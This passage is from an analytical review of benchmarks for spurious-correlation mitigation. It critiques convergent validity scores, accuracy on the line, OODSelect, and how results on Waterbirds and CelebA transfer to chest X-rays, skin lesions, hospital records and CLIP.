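| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | MetaShift, ReSample | 35.56% |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | Citybirds, ReWeight | 86.68% |
| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | NICO++, Focal | 59.25% |

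Choosing by the nearest benchmark beats Group DRO on six of the eight datasets, but by only 0.35 points on average across all eight. It does 0.49 points worse than ReSample on average. That deficit comes entirely from MetaShift, where it selects LISA and scores 7.7 points below ReSample. On the other seven datasets, it averages about 0.5 points above ReSample. If MetaShift's worst group has 65 photographs, the loss there amounts to only about five of them, so it is no more reliable than the method's favorable results.

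A method chosen for its score on one benchmark may not be a good choice even for a nearly identical one. For example, choosing LISA for Citybirds because of its Waterbirds score gives a result 0.9 points below Group DRO's.

Dollar Street is the closest of these to a practical test, since Bell and colleagues used it only to try out the approach. Choosing a method by the nearest benchmark raised worst-group accuracy from 58.65% to 59.25%. The choice of Focal depends on its score on NICO++, where Group DRO scored 33.33%, ReSample 35.56% and Focal 37.78%. These scores equal 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, so a single answer may have decided the recommendation. NICO++ also has no convergent validity score, although the procedure is meant to use only valid benchmarks.

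Bell and colleagues note that Dollar Street has a low $K$ and question whether methods for spurious correlations are the right way to reduce its regional differences. Their other recommendation, to average only over valid benchmarks, improved on Group DRO in six of nine cases when they included CivilComments. If the two methods were equally likely to do better in each case, a result at least that good would occur about a quarter of the time.

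### How precise the validity scores are

Each convergent validity score comes from a line fitted to at most ten points, and each point is a correlation across about 20 methods. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a rank correlation across 15 models when the true correlation is near zero. If each point here has a standard error of 0.2, the errors are independent, and the lines leave out ImageNetBG and NICO++, then the scores have standard errors of about 0.13 for Waterbirds and 0.18 for Colored MNIST. The difference between their scores, 0.41 and 0.24, could easily be due to chance.

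Small benchmarks can also rank methods differently when they measure the same thing. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark for tables that contain text, derives the expected agreement between two independent benchmarks of $N$ datasets each. The rankings become identical as $N$ grows, at a rate that depends on the two models that are hardest to tell apart. Several leading mitigation methods score within a point of each other, so some disagreement is expected even between valid benchmarks.

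Outliers make the scores even less reliable. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this for the standard deviation they use to measure Discriminative Power. In the SubpopBench results for CelebA, leaving out MMD, an outlier, reduces the standard deviation across methods from 17.9 to 13.9 points. Pearson's $r$ is also sensitive to outliers.

The text benchmarks have a more basic problem, because $K$ depends on the network. Bell and colleagues write that a $K$ from a ResNet can't be compared with one from BERT, so they left CivilComments out of the nearest-benchmark test. But the convergent validity scores for CivilComments and MultiNLI rely on such comparisons, since nearly all the other benchmarks contain images. The scores of 0.30 for CivilComments and −0.04 for MultiNLI are therefore weak evidence about the validity of either benchmark.

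The use of a slope is also questionable. A benchmark that agreed perfectly with every other benchmark would have a flat line, and therefore a convergent validity of zero. A flat line at $r = 0.9$ gets the same score as one at $r = 0$, although agreement at $r = 0.9$ would be very useful to anyone choosing a method.

### Citybirds as a near copy

Bell and colleagues added Citybirds as a sanity check, which it passed because it has the same $K$ as Waterbirds. But the validity score for Waterbirds also includes Citybirds, as the only point with a difference in $K$ of exactly zero. The two datasets share their bird images, group sizes and generating code, so they are likely to agree for reasons that have little to do with difficulty.

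Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced convergent validity in the psychology paper *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They classed agreement between very similar measurements as reliability and reserved validity for agreement between very different ones. By that standard, the agreement between Citybirds and Waterbirds mainly shows that Waterbirds gives repeatable results.

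With the same eight comparison benchmarks as before, replacing Citybirds with an unrelated benchmark that has the same $K$ but a 0.35 lower correlation with Waterbirds would reduce Waterbirds' score from 0.41 to about 0.30, the same as CivilComments' score.

More recent evidence suggests that benchmarks often agree because they share a design. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared the rankings of 53 language models on benchmarks of capability and safety. Results for gender bias and racial bias from the same benchmark correlated more strongly than results for the same kind of bias from different benchmarks. In a regression that included both factors, a shared scoring format predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared concept did. These benchmarks do not test trained mitigation methods, so the size of the effect may differ for Waterbirds.

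### What a stronger test would include

Campbell and Fiske also required discriminant validity, meaning that a test should not correlate too highly with tests of something else. One of their examples was a "social intelligence" test that R. L. Thorndike examined in 1936. Three of its parts correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other but at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a general mental alertness test, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

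Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments all have imbalanced classes, so their scores may partly reflect how well a method handles rare labels rather than spurious correlations. Comparing them with benchmarks that have rare labels but no usable cue would help to test this. Animals vs. Plants could serve as one such control, but one is not enough, and Bell and colleagues used it mainly to check $K$. Desai and colleagues ran a similar test on BBQ, a benchmark meant to measure social bias. Its accuracy scores correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23).

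It is also hard to choose what to compare a benchmark with. Bell and colleagues take the idea of convergent validity from *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), where Jacobs and Wallach define it as agreement with measures that researchers have already validated. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparison with poorly validated measures can give "a false sense of security". Researchers have not yet validated any benchmark for spurious correlations. Meeting the ERM Failure and Discriminative Power requirements is a weak substitute for validation, since Animals vs. Plants meets both.

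Computing $K$ also requires group labels and two trained networks, one ERM and one reweighted. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) measures worst-group accuracy on CelebA and UrbanCars for models that classify images without training on either dataset, so $K$ cannot be computed in that setting.

Few later papers seem to have used $K$ or responded to the audit, and researchers still use the benchmarks it found weak. Park and colleagues tested on MultiNLI and MetaShift in 2025, and *SAGE* used MetaShift in 2026. The four benchmarks that Jo and colleagues chose in October 2026 (Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments) all have convergent validity scores of at least 0.24, but they were already the usual choices. A separate audit, *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, finds that the test data in many popular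 benchmarks do not penalise models for relying on the spurious correlation.

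## Whether the test data penalises reliance on the cue

Relying on a spurious cue lowers a model's test accuracy only if the cue is unreliable enough in the test data. In Colored MNIST, the digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment, and colour agrees 85% of the time in the combined training data. If colour's agreement fell to 80% in the test, a network that follows colour would still score 80%, while one that follows shape would score 75%. Following colour gives lower accuracy than following shape only when colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time.

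### How far the correlation has to move

Most networks use some of both properties. Let $c$ be the share of conflicts between colour and shape in which a network follows colour, and let $q$ be the probability that colour agrees with the label. The network's accuracy is then

$$0.75 + (q - 0.75)\,c$$

Training accuracy is $0.75 + 0.10\,c$, since $q$ is 0.85 in training. Each point of training accuracy that a network gains by following colour therefore changes its test accuracy by $(q - 0.75)/0.10$ points, where $q$ is the value in the test data.

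| Colour agrees in the test | Follows shape | Follows colour | Test points per training point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 75% | 85% | +1.0 |
| 80% | 75% | 80% | +0.5 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 70% | 75% | 70% | −0.5 |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | −2.5 |
| 10% (the usual test) | 75% | 10% | −6.5 |

At 70% agreement, colour still usually indicates the right label, but a network that relies on it loses five points. The usual test sets agreement at 10%, far lower than it needs to be to make colour harmful.

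The size of the shift can also reverse the ranking of methods. IRM did far better than ERM in the usual test, where Arjovsky and colleagues' scores correspond to a $c$ of about 0.89 for ERM and 0.12 for IRM. If the cue agreed with the label in 80% of test examples, the same values of $c$ would give ERM about 79% and IRM about 76%, and IRM would look useless on that test alone.

Even Colored MNIST penalises reliance on colour only in some of its environments. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) uses a version with three environments, in which the correlation between colour and label in the first two is reversed in the third. The baseline methods did badly only when the third was the test environment. Adding a training environment with the reversed correlation brought their worst result much closer to their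 typical one, but adding another with the usual correlation did not.

### Well-specified benchmarks and accuracy on the line

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* turns this observation into a general requirement. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), a plain-language account of that paper, describes a benchmark as misspecified if models that use every correlation in the training data still do well on the new data. In a well-specified benchmark, relying on spurious correlations hurts performance on the new data.

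*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, gives the condition in words. The non-causal correlations must either reverse in the test data or have a sufficiently reduced signal-to-noise ratio. In the example above, 10% agreement is a reversal and 70% is a sufficient reduction, but 80% is neither. The threshold depends on how reliable the alternative is, so the cue alone does not determine it.

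Researchers often have no annotation of the cue, and then they cannot check this condition directly. They can, however, train many models and compare accuracy on familiar data with accuracy on shifted data. "Accuracy on the line" is the pattern in which both rise together. The usual definition requires that every model $f$ in the comparison satisfies

$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(f)) - a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(f))\right| \le \epsilon$$

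Here ID ("in-distribution") means familiar data and OOD ("out-of-distribution") means shifted data. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, stretches differences near 0% and 100%. If $\epsilon$ is small, the models lie close to a line, which rises when $a$ is positive. When $a$ is negative, models that do better on familiar data do worse on shifted data, which is the inverse pattern.

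*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks* derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. It finds that when these conditions hold, accuracy on the line (a strong correlation across models between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy) disappears. It also audits leading datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and finds accuracy on the line in most of them. By this argument, most of those datasets do not test robustness to spurious correlations, although researchers use them for that purpose.

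The converse does not hold, because a benchmark without accuracy on the line can still be a bad test. For example, the shift may be so severe that every model fails.

The result also depends on which models are compared. If the networks in the Colored MNIST example all ignored colour and differed only in how well they classified digits, their training and test accuracies would rise together even with the colours reversed. A rising line is therefore good evidence of misspecification only if the models differ in how much they use the cue.

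### Average and worst-group accuracy on the same images

Whether a dataset penalises reliance on the cue also depends on how its users compute the score. The balanced test set of Waterbirds penalises reliance on the background, but averaging accuracy across groups, weighted by each group's share of the training data, rewards it.

Worst-group accuracy has the opposite effect. In a minority group, $q$ is 0, so scoring only that group completely reverses the correlation, even in a natural benchmark whose training and test data have the same proportions. CelebA and CivilComments can therefore penalise reliance on the cue without changes to their data, although rare labels also affect the score.

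CivilComments gives different results with the two kinds of score. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.98 across models between accuracy on familiar comments and overall accuracy on shifted ones, which is almost perfect "accuracy on the line".

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) used worst-group accuracy instead and found a trade-off with average accuracy. When they fine-tuned a small BERT model, the two usually peaked at different epochs. The trade-off was minimal when they trained only a linear classifier on fixed BERT features. They compared epochs as well as methods, so the choice of score may not explain the whole difference from the 0.98.

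Teney and colleagues found an inverse pattern on Waterbirds, both with fine-tuning and with a linear classifier. They describe the correlation between bird and background as reversed in the test split, but the split is balanced, and the reversal comes from the worst-group score.

### The case that harmful correlations are rare

Correlations that help on familiar data but hurt performance on other data may be uncommon, which would be a more optimistic explanation for accuracy on the line. Benchmarks with reversed colours or swapped backgrounds may therefore exaggerate the problem.

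Several large studies support this reading. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, which has seven datasets, and found that carefully implemented ERM matched the best methods on all of them. Teney and colleagues summarise two others. Miller and colleagues found an almost systematic linear relation between the two accuracies after the $\Phi^{-1}$ transformation. Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on many datasets and saw rising lines, vertical lines, low horizontal lines and shapeless clouds, but no falling lines.

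Mania and Sra attribute the rising lines to mild shifts. As Teney and colleagues report it, this explanation requires that individual examples be about as likely in the shifted data as in the familiar data, and that a model rarely get an example right when a more accurate model gets it wrong.

*OoD Bench* (2022) suggests why such datasets may reveal little about reliance on spurious cues. It distinguishes diversity shift, where the new data look different, from correlation shift, where a feature's relation to the label changes, and notes that most earlier research concentrated on datasets dominated by diversity shift. In PACS, one of the DomainBed datasets, a network can be trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons and tested on sketches. A sketch of a dog is hard for a network that has learned textures, but not because a background that went with one class in training now goes with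 another.

### Inverse patterns in collected data

Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed cases where out-of-distribution performance falls as in-distribution performance rises, because they compared too narrow a range of models. Their main evidence comes from Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals used for tumour detection.

They took ten networks that differed only in their pretraining seed, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer with ten more seeds for between one and ten epochs. This gave 1,000 ordinary ERM models. They also trained linear classifiers 24 at a time, with an extra loss that penalised them for relying on the same features as each other.

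For nearly every pretrained network, accuracy on the new hospital fell as accuracy on the familiar hospitals rose. The decline was small among the ERM models, whose accuracy on familiar hospitals varied little, and much clearer among the deliberately varied classifiers. For some of those classifiers, training first improved both accuracies, then raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals while lowering it on the new one.

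Teney and colleagues then reproduced the earlier finding from the same data. When they kept only ERM models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten pretrained networks together, the plot showed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported, instead of the falling lines. The differences between pretrained networks were large enough to hide the trend within each.

They tested five more datasets and counted inverse patterns in four. That count is generous because it includes yearbook portraits, where the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models. The clearest inverse pattern in natural data came from paper abstracts sorted into 172 subject categories, with training and test data from different periods. Hospital readmission records, also split by time, showed a mostly positive relation.

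A theorem in the paper gives one mechanism. In a linear regression where some features are stable and others have noise levels that change between settings, adding an unstable feature always lowers the error on familiar data, but raises it on shifted data if the feature's noise level changes enough. The Colored MNIST example has the same kind of threshold, and neither result shows how often real features cross it.

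Model selection can hide the trade-off between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data, even in a benchmark that clearly penalises reliance on the cue. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between the two accuracies on Spawrious. Teney and colleagues object that the comparison could not have found one, because selecting models by accuracy on familiar data left only those that scored 98–99% there. This selection would have discarded any model that was more robust but less accurate on familiar data.

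### How OODSelect finds subsets

Salaudeen, the first author of the audit, also led the work on a second reply to the optimistic reading. With Zhang and others, he argued that a rising line for a whole test set can hide a falling line for a large part of it. Their method, OODSelect, searches for such a part:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the familiar data, with different architectures, pretraining and settings.
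2. Record which of the shifted test examples each model classifies correctly.
3. Choose a subset size $S$, and search for the $S$ examples on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with accuracy on familiar data.

In symbols, the search solves

$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^d} \; \mathrm{corr}\left(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}, \mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}^{s}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{j=1}^{d} s_j = S$$

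where $s_j$ is 1 if the subset includes example $j$. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the method lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1 and improves the values by gradient descent.

Salaudeen and colleagues call a correlation below −0.3 inverse. The table shows the largest subset that met this threshold in each dataset, with Pearson's $r$ and the rank correlation $\rho$. VLCS combines object photographs from four sources, and TerraIncognita contains pictures from wildlife cameras at different locations.

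| Dataset | $r$, whole test set | Largest inverse subset | Share of test set | $r$, subset | $\rho$, subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| CivilComments | 0.98 | 25,000 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| VLCS | 0.95 | 800 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
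| TerraIncognita | 0.89 | 1,500 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| PACS | 0.81 | 250 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

Only the chest X-rays clearly support the phrase "more than half" in the paper's abstract. CivilComments may too, since the next size tested after 25,000 was 50,000, where the correlation was back to 0.98.

The two correlation coefficients have opposite signs for hospital 5 and PACS, so a few unusual models probably produce the negative $r$ there. Salaudeen and colleagues write that their conclusions hold with rank correlations, which is true of most datasets but not of these two subsets.

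### Whether searching for the pattern proves it

A search for examples on which better models do worse will tend to find some. The size of the subset is also less impressive than it sounds, because removing a few examples can reverse the ranking of two models. For example, two models might be tested on 100 examples, with both right on 75, only the better model right on 15, and only the weaker one right on the other 10. The better model then wins by 90 to 85. If six of the 15 examples that only it gets right are removed, it loses by 84 to 85 on the remaining 94. That subset has 94% of the data and shows the "inverse" pattern, although the two models differ on only 19 of its examples.

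Salaudeen and colleagues' most important control is for chance. They used 60% of the models to find the subset, 20% to choose the settings, and the remaining 20% to calculate the reported correlations. If the selected examples merely reflected the quirks of particular models, the pattern should have vanished in the held-out models. In a stricter version for the chest X-rays, they used different architecture families for the search and the test. The inverse correlation weakened but did not disappear.

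Random subsets of the same sizes generally kept the positive correlation. Subsets chosen because their images were least similar to the training images, as measured with CLIP, also kept it in most cases. Subsets chosen separately at different sizes overlapped more than expected by chance.

These controls show that certain examples consistently go against the general trend, but not that a spurious cue is the reason, because label errors could have the same effect. If some images in a two-class task have the wrong label, a model that recognises 70% of them is marked correct on 30%, and one that recognises 90% is marked correct on only 10%.

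Salaudeen and colleagues also selected the examples that models misclassified most often, to check for general difficulty and label noise. The correlations on these subsets were mostly near zero, but the control is weaker than that suggests. Many of the small subsets have a correlation of exactly 0.00, presumably because every model got every example wrong and there was no variation to correlate. On larger subsets of 2,500 to 10,000 X-rays, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.44. Difficulty or wrong labels may therefore explain part of the pattern, though OODSelect's subsets of the same sizes had correlations of −0.95 or lower.

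A shift in the balance of classes is another possible explanation. If models that do better on familiar comments label fewer of them toxic, they will do worse on toxic comments whatever cue they use. This is unlikely for the X-ray data, where 39% of the selected images and 38% of all images had no abnormal finding. The paper gives no such comparison for CivilComments, where toxic comments are rare.

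A further result favours the spurious-cue explanation. Salaudeen and colleagues tested vision-language models not trained specifically on these tasks, and on the selected subsets their two accuracies correlated at 0.62 to 1.00. Wrong labels should have hurt the better models in this group too, so the result suggests that the problem comes from something models learn from the particular training data. Salaudeen and colleagues decline to treat it as evidence of robustness, because the two sets of images were either both familiar to these models or both unfamiliar.

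There is little direct evidence about the cues. On TerraIncognita, the excluded pictures tended to show centred animals in daylight, while the selected ones included partly hidden animals and infrared shots. Among the X-rays, 68% of the selected images were in a category of pleural conditions, compared with 61% overall. Language models described the subsets inconsistently, and one description they suggested for VLCS, a set of everyday photographs, was "x-ray or radiographic".

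OODSelect therefore shows that spurious correlations can do harm even when in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy rise together, but it does not measure how common spurious correlations are. The evidence supports the conference version of its abstract, which says that the positive correlation between the two accuracies "can be" an artifact of aggregation, rather than another version, which says that it "is often" one.

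Part of the dispute is about what "spurious" means. Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge the view that a correlation that holds in aggregate is not spurious. They reply that a link between occupation and gender, for example, may persist in both training and test data and still cause errors for people who do not fit it. A model could reasonably use such a link if the goal is high average accuracy, but not if the goal is to perform well on the worst-off group. Average accuracy on a natural test set is the wrong measure for that second goal.

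### Events that change the correlation

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks* recommends looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, as a middle way between reversing a cue artificially and hoping that collected data will happen to penalise reliance on it. In causal inference, an intervention changes one part of a system from outside. Recolouring digits to make Colored MNIST is an artificial intervention. In a natural intervention, an event makes the change, and researchers collect data from before and after it.

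Stanford HAI gives an example of a correlation that such an event might break. In one set of chest X-rays, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that looks for the tube will miss patients who have not yet been treated. Suppose an emergency forced a hospital to X-ray many patients earlier, before inserting any tubes. The tube would become a much worse guide to the diagnosis, while a collapsed lung would look the same. The images and the change in correlation would both be real, and researchers would know when and why the correlation changed.

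Test data collected during an emergency would still lack much of the control that a constructed benchmark provides. Besides changing the correlation, an emergency can change which patients arrive, how ill they are and which machines the staff use, so a drop in accuracy could have several causes. Researchers also cannot set the strength of the new correlation or repeat the event at five different strengths.

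An event also doesn't guarantee a shift large enough to make the cue harmful. Of the two time-based datasets mentioned above, paper abstracts produced a clear trade-off, but readmission records mostly did not. If the cue is annotated, researchers can count how often it agrees with the label before and after the event, and compare models that use it with models that don't. Selecting only events that make the cue harmful would give a better test of mitigation methods, but it would also make harmful shifts look more common than they are.

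## Whether results carry over to medical images and large pretrained models

A mitigation method is useful in practice only if it works on data that people collected for their own purposes, such as diagnosing patients.

### A warning from ImageNet

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) asked a similar question about ImageNet classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. They tested 204 models under 213 conditions. Some conditions altered existing images with noise, blur, simulated fog or tiny changes computed to fool a network. Others used unmodified photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2, a dataset made by repeating the original collection process. Robustness to the altered images was at best a weak predictor of robustness to the unmodified ones.

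More accurate models usually do better on shifted data too, so Taori and colleagues subtracted that advantage. They called the remainder effective robustness:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy of ordinary models with the same standard accuracy. Most techniques for improving robustness left $\rho$ near zero. Networks trained to resist adversarial changes gained 6.7 points of effective robustness on one set of video frames, but the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate there than an ordinary ResNet-50. Only larger and more varied training data helped on several natural shifts, and not every model trained on more data benefited.

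The analogy with group benchmarks is loose. Blur damages an image, whereas Waterbirds keeps the bird clear and changes which background goes with it. Taori and colleagues tested trained networks on datasets they had not been trained on, whereas Group DRO is both trained and tested on CelebA. Their result shows that robustness to one kind of change need not bring robustness to another, but not that the ranking of mitigation methods will change.

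Later findings also suggest that training data affects robustness. CLIP is unusually robust to natural distribution shifts, but *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) and *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) both found that it becomes less robust after further training on ImageNet. Researchers still often tested on corrupted images because natural test sets are expensive to build, according to *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021).

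In an experiment closer to this question, Kirichenko and colleagues applied DFR to a network that had learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs to rely on backgrounds. DFR reduced that reliance with little loss of accuracy on the original images.

### Chest X-rays

CheXpert, the X-ray collection in Bell and colleagues' audit, has over 200,000 images. The usual task is to tell whether an image shows an abnormality, and combining that label with gender and race (White, Black or other) gives 12 groups.

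*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares methods on CheXpert and the standard benchmarks. The table gives results without group labels, with settings chosen by worst-class validation accuracy. CRT retrains the last layer on balanced classes. MARLA, the paper's own method, finds the directions in a network's features along which its likely errors vary most and corrects the classifier only along those directions.

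| Method | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | CheXpert, worst group | CheXpert, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 57.6% | 41.7% | 88.6% |
| LISA | 77.5% | 57.8% | 37.4% | 81.9% |
| CVaR DRO | 75.5% | 60.2% | 50.2% | 73.7% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.4% | 75.2% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 69.6% | 74.6% | 79.3% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 82.8% | 75.3% | 79.6% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 75.8% | 79.1% |

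On CheXpert, balancing the classes improves on ERM by 33 points, and DFR and MARLA add only about one point. On Waterbirds, DFR and MARLA lead CRT by 13 and 14 points. DFR's lead on Waterbirds probably comes partly from the balanced backgrounds in the validation set, a balance that CheXpert lacks.

Balancing also lowers average accuracy by nine points on CheXpert, but raises it on Waterbirds. A likely explanation is that ERM rarely predicts the less common label on CheXpert, and balancing makes the network predict it more often. This helps the worst group but doesn't necessarily reduce the network's reliance on race or gender.

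*Let Samples Speak* reports a similar pattern. Its method nearly matched Group DRO on Waterbirds (91.1% against 91.4%) but trailed it on CheXpert (70.2% against 74.5%). Both methods did far better on CheXpert than ERM, which reached 31.2%, but CRT's 74.6% in the other paper suggests that plain class balancing would have done as well.

Excluding MARLA and a method that used group labels, ten of the methods that Gourabathina and colleagues tested have scores on all the relevant datasets. The rank correlation between these ten methods' scores on CheXpert and their scores on the other datasets is 0.83 for CelebA, 0.39 for Waterbirds and 0.20 for CivilComments. The same four methods lead on CelebA and CheXpert, in the same order.

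This favours CelebA over Waterbirds as a guide to X-rays, but a naturally occurring spurious correlation is evidently not enough to make a benchmark a good guide, since CivilComments has one too and does worst. The approximate 95% intervals for CelebA (0.42 to 0.96) and Waterbirds (−0.31 to 0.82) overlap widely. Much of the difference comes from LISA, which ranks fourth of the ten methods on Waterbirds, second on CivilComments and last on CheXpert. Without LISA, the correlations with CheXpert are 0.88 for CelebA, 0.58 for Waterbirds and 0.53 for CivilComments.

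### Skin lesions

ISIC is a collection of skin photographs for telling malignant lesions from benign ones. Coloured patches appear next to many benign lesions, so a network can use a patch as a sign that a lesion is benign.

Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, measured performance on ISIC by AUROC, the probability that a network gives a random malignant lesion a higher risk score than a random benign one. The table also gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Their own method, NCT, sends easy and hard examples to different branches of a network.

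| Method | Waterbirds | ISIC, all images | ISIC, no patches | ISIC, histopathology subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3% | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.875 |
| JTT | 86.7% | 0.892 | 0.862 | 0.827 |
| Group DRO | 90.7% | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.875 |
| DFR | 92.1% | 0.957 | 0.922 | 0.876 |
| NCT | 88.0% | 0.959 | 0.924 | 0.880 |

Methods that gain 23 to 29 points on Waterbirds gain almost nothing on ISIC, and JTT does clearly worse than ERM. NCT ranks first on all three ISIC measures, but its lead over ERM is at most 0.005.

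The choice of measure explains part of this. AUROC depends only on the order of the risk scores, so a method can't raise it just by predicting the rare class more often. Most of the improvement on CheXpert may have come from doing that.

Relying on patches is also unlikely to lower a network's score on this test. Garg and colleagues count only three groups in ISIC, and none contains malignant lesions with a patch, so a patch is good evidence of a benign lesion in the test images too. Images without patches all lack the cue, so it can't directly cause a network to rank two of them in the wrong order. A network that makes less use of a helpful cue would be expected to score lower on all images, as group DRO does. Detecting the harm from relying on patches would require photographs of malignant lesions with patches.

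### Hospital records

Gourabathina and colleagues also used GRACE, a registry of patients with acute coronary syndrome, where the outcome is death in hospital. JTT, a popular method, had a worst-group accuracy of 67.2%, far below ERM's 93.3% and MARLA's 94.2%. The groups are defined only by age and sex, not by outcome, so JTT's low score may not mean that it does serious harm. Since 3.9% of the test patients died, predicting survival for everyone would give an average accuracy of 96.1%, above both ERM's 95.1% and MARLA's 95.8%. A method that identified more of the deaths but raised more false alarms could therefore have lower accuracy.

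MIMIC-IV, a set of hospital records grouped by race and gender, has the same problem. ERM averages 80.0%, which is also the share of test patients who did not return to hospital within 30 days. We can't tell from these scores whether a mitigation method would help doctors find the patients at risk.

### Groups missing from the annotations

All these comparisons assume that the annotated groups include the ones that matter. Gourabathina and colleagues examined what happens to a group that is left out of Group DRO. They prove that, however the population is divided into groups, there is at least one group for which, if it is left out, either ERM is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups or some optimal Group DRO solution has a higher loss on the omitted group than ERM does. The theorem does not show that omission harms every group.

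They measured the possible harm on generated data with five reliable features and two misleading ones. The misleading features' correlation with the label in the known groups was reversed in the unknown group. Group DRO was less accurate than ERM on the unknown group in all 12 settings, by 6 to 40 points (23 on average).

The experiment's design makes the harm unusually large. The unknown group had no weight in Group DRO's loss, so Group DRO effectively never trained on it, while ERM did. With one known group, Group DRO has nothing to balance and trains on that group alone, yet this setting produced drops of 22 to 40 points. The comparison therefore mostly measures the harm from discarding a group whose correlations are reversed. In practice, people without an annotation usually still belong to some known group and contribute to its loss.

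The experiments on real data are arranged that way, and there Group DRO did not do worse than ERM. Gourabathina and colleagues defined the training groups by one attribute and then tested on all the groups:

| Dataset | Known attribute | ERM | CRT | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | Race | 41.7% | 71.1% | 69.6% |
| CheXpert | Gender | 41.7% | 71.2% | 70.0% |
| CivilComments | Black | 48.0% | 62.8% | 66.7% |
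| CivilComments | LGBTQ | 48.0% | 63.1% | 62.9% |
| CivilComments | Muslim | 48.0% | 61.5% | 63.3% |

Group DRO gains 28 points over ERM on CheXpert and 15 to 19 on CivilComments, though CRT does about as well without using the attribute in training. The CivilComments gain is uncertain, because the same paper lists 63.2% for ERM in another comparison, which would reduce the gain to at most 3.5 points. Worst-group accuracy could also rise while accuracy falls for an omitted group that had middling accuracy. The evidence for harm to unannotated groups consists of a theorem showing that it can happen and an extreme simulation.

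### Pretrained models on the old benchmarks

The methods in these comparisons start from a modest pretrained network and train it on the benchmark. Many people now use large pretrained models with no further training. CLIP, for example, can classify a photograph "zero-shot" by checking which of several short descriptions matches it best.

*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested CLIP on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on waterbirds was 88.3% on water and 70.1% on land, and its accuracy on landbirds was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The wrong background lowered accuracy by 18 points for waterbirds and 9 for landbirds, compared with 24 and 26 points for the ERM network in the first section.

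CLIP did not learn this from the Waterbirds training set, so the 95% correlation there can't be the cause. It may have learned from web data that ducks and lakes go together, or the composites may be unlike the images it was trained on. When a model isn't trained on the benchmark's training data, the makers of Waterbirds still control the test images, but they don't control or know the strength of the correlation the model learned. This removes one of the main advantages of a constructed benchmark.

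Researchers still test large pretrained models on Waterbirds. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) looks for background features among 4,096 components in the last four layers of a large CLIP model. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how closely each component relates to backgrounds or locations, and the method switches off those rated 3 or higher. This requires no group labels or retraining, but someone still has to know that the background is the spurious feature.

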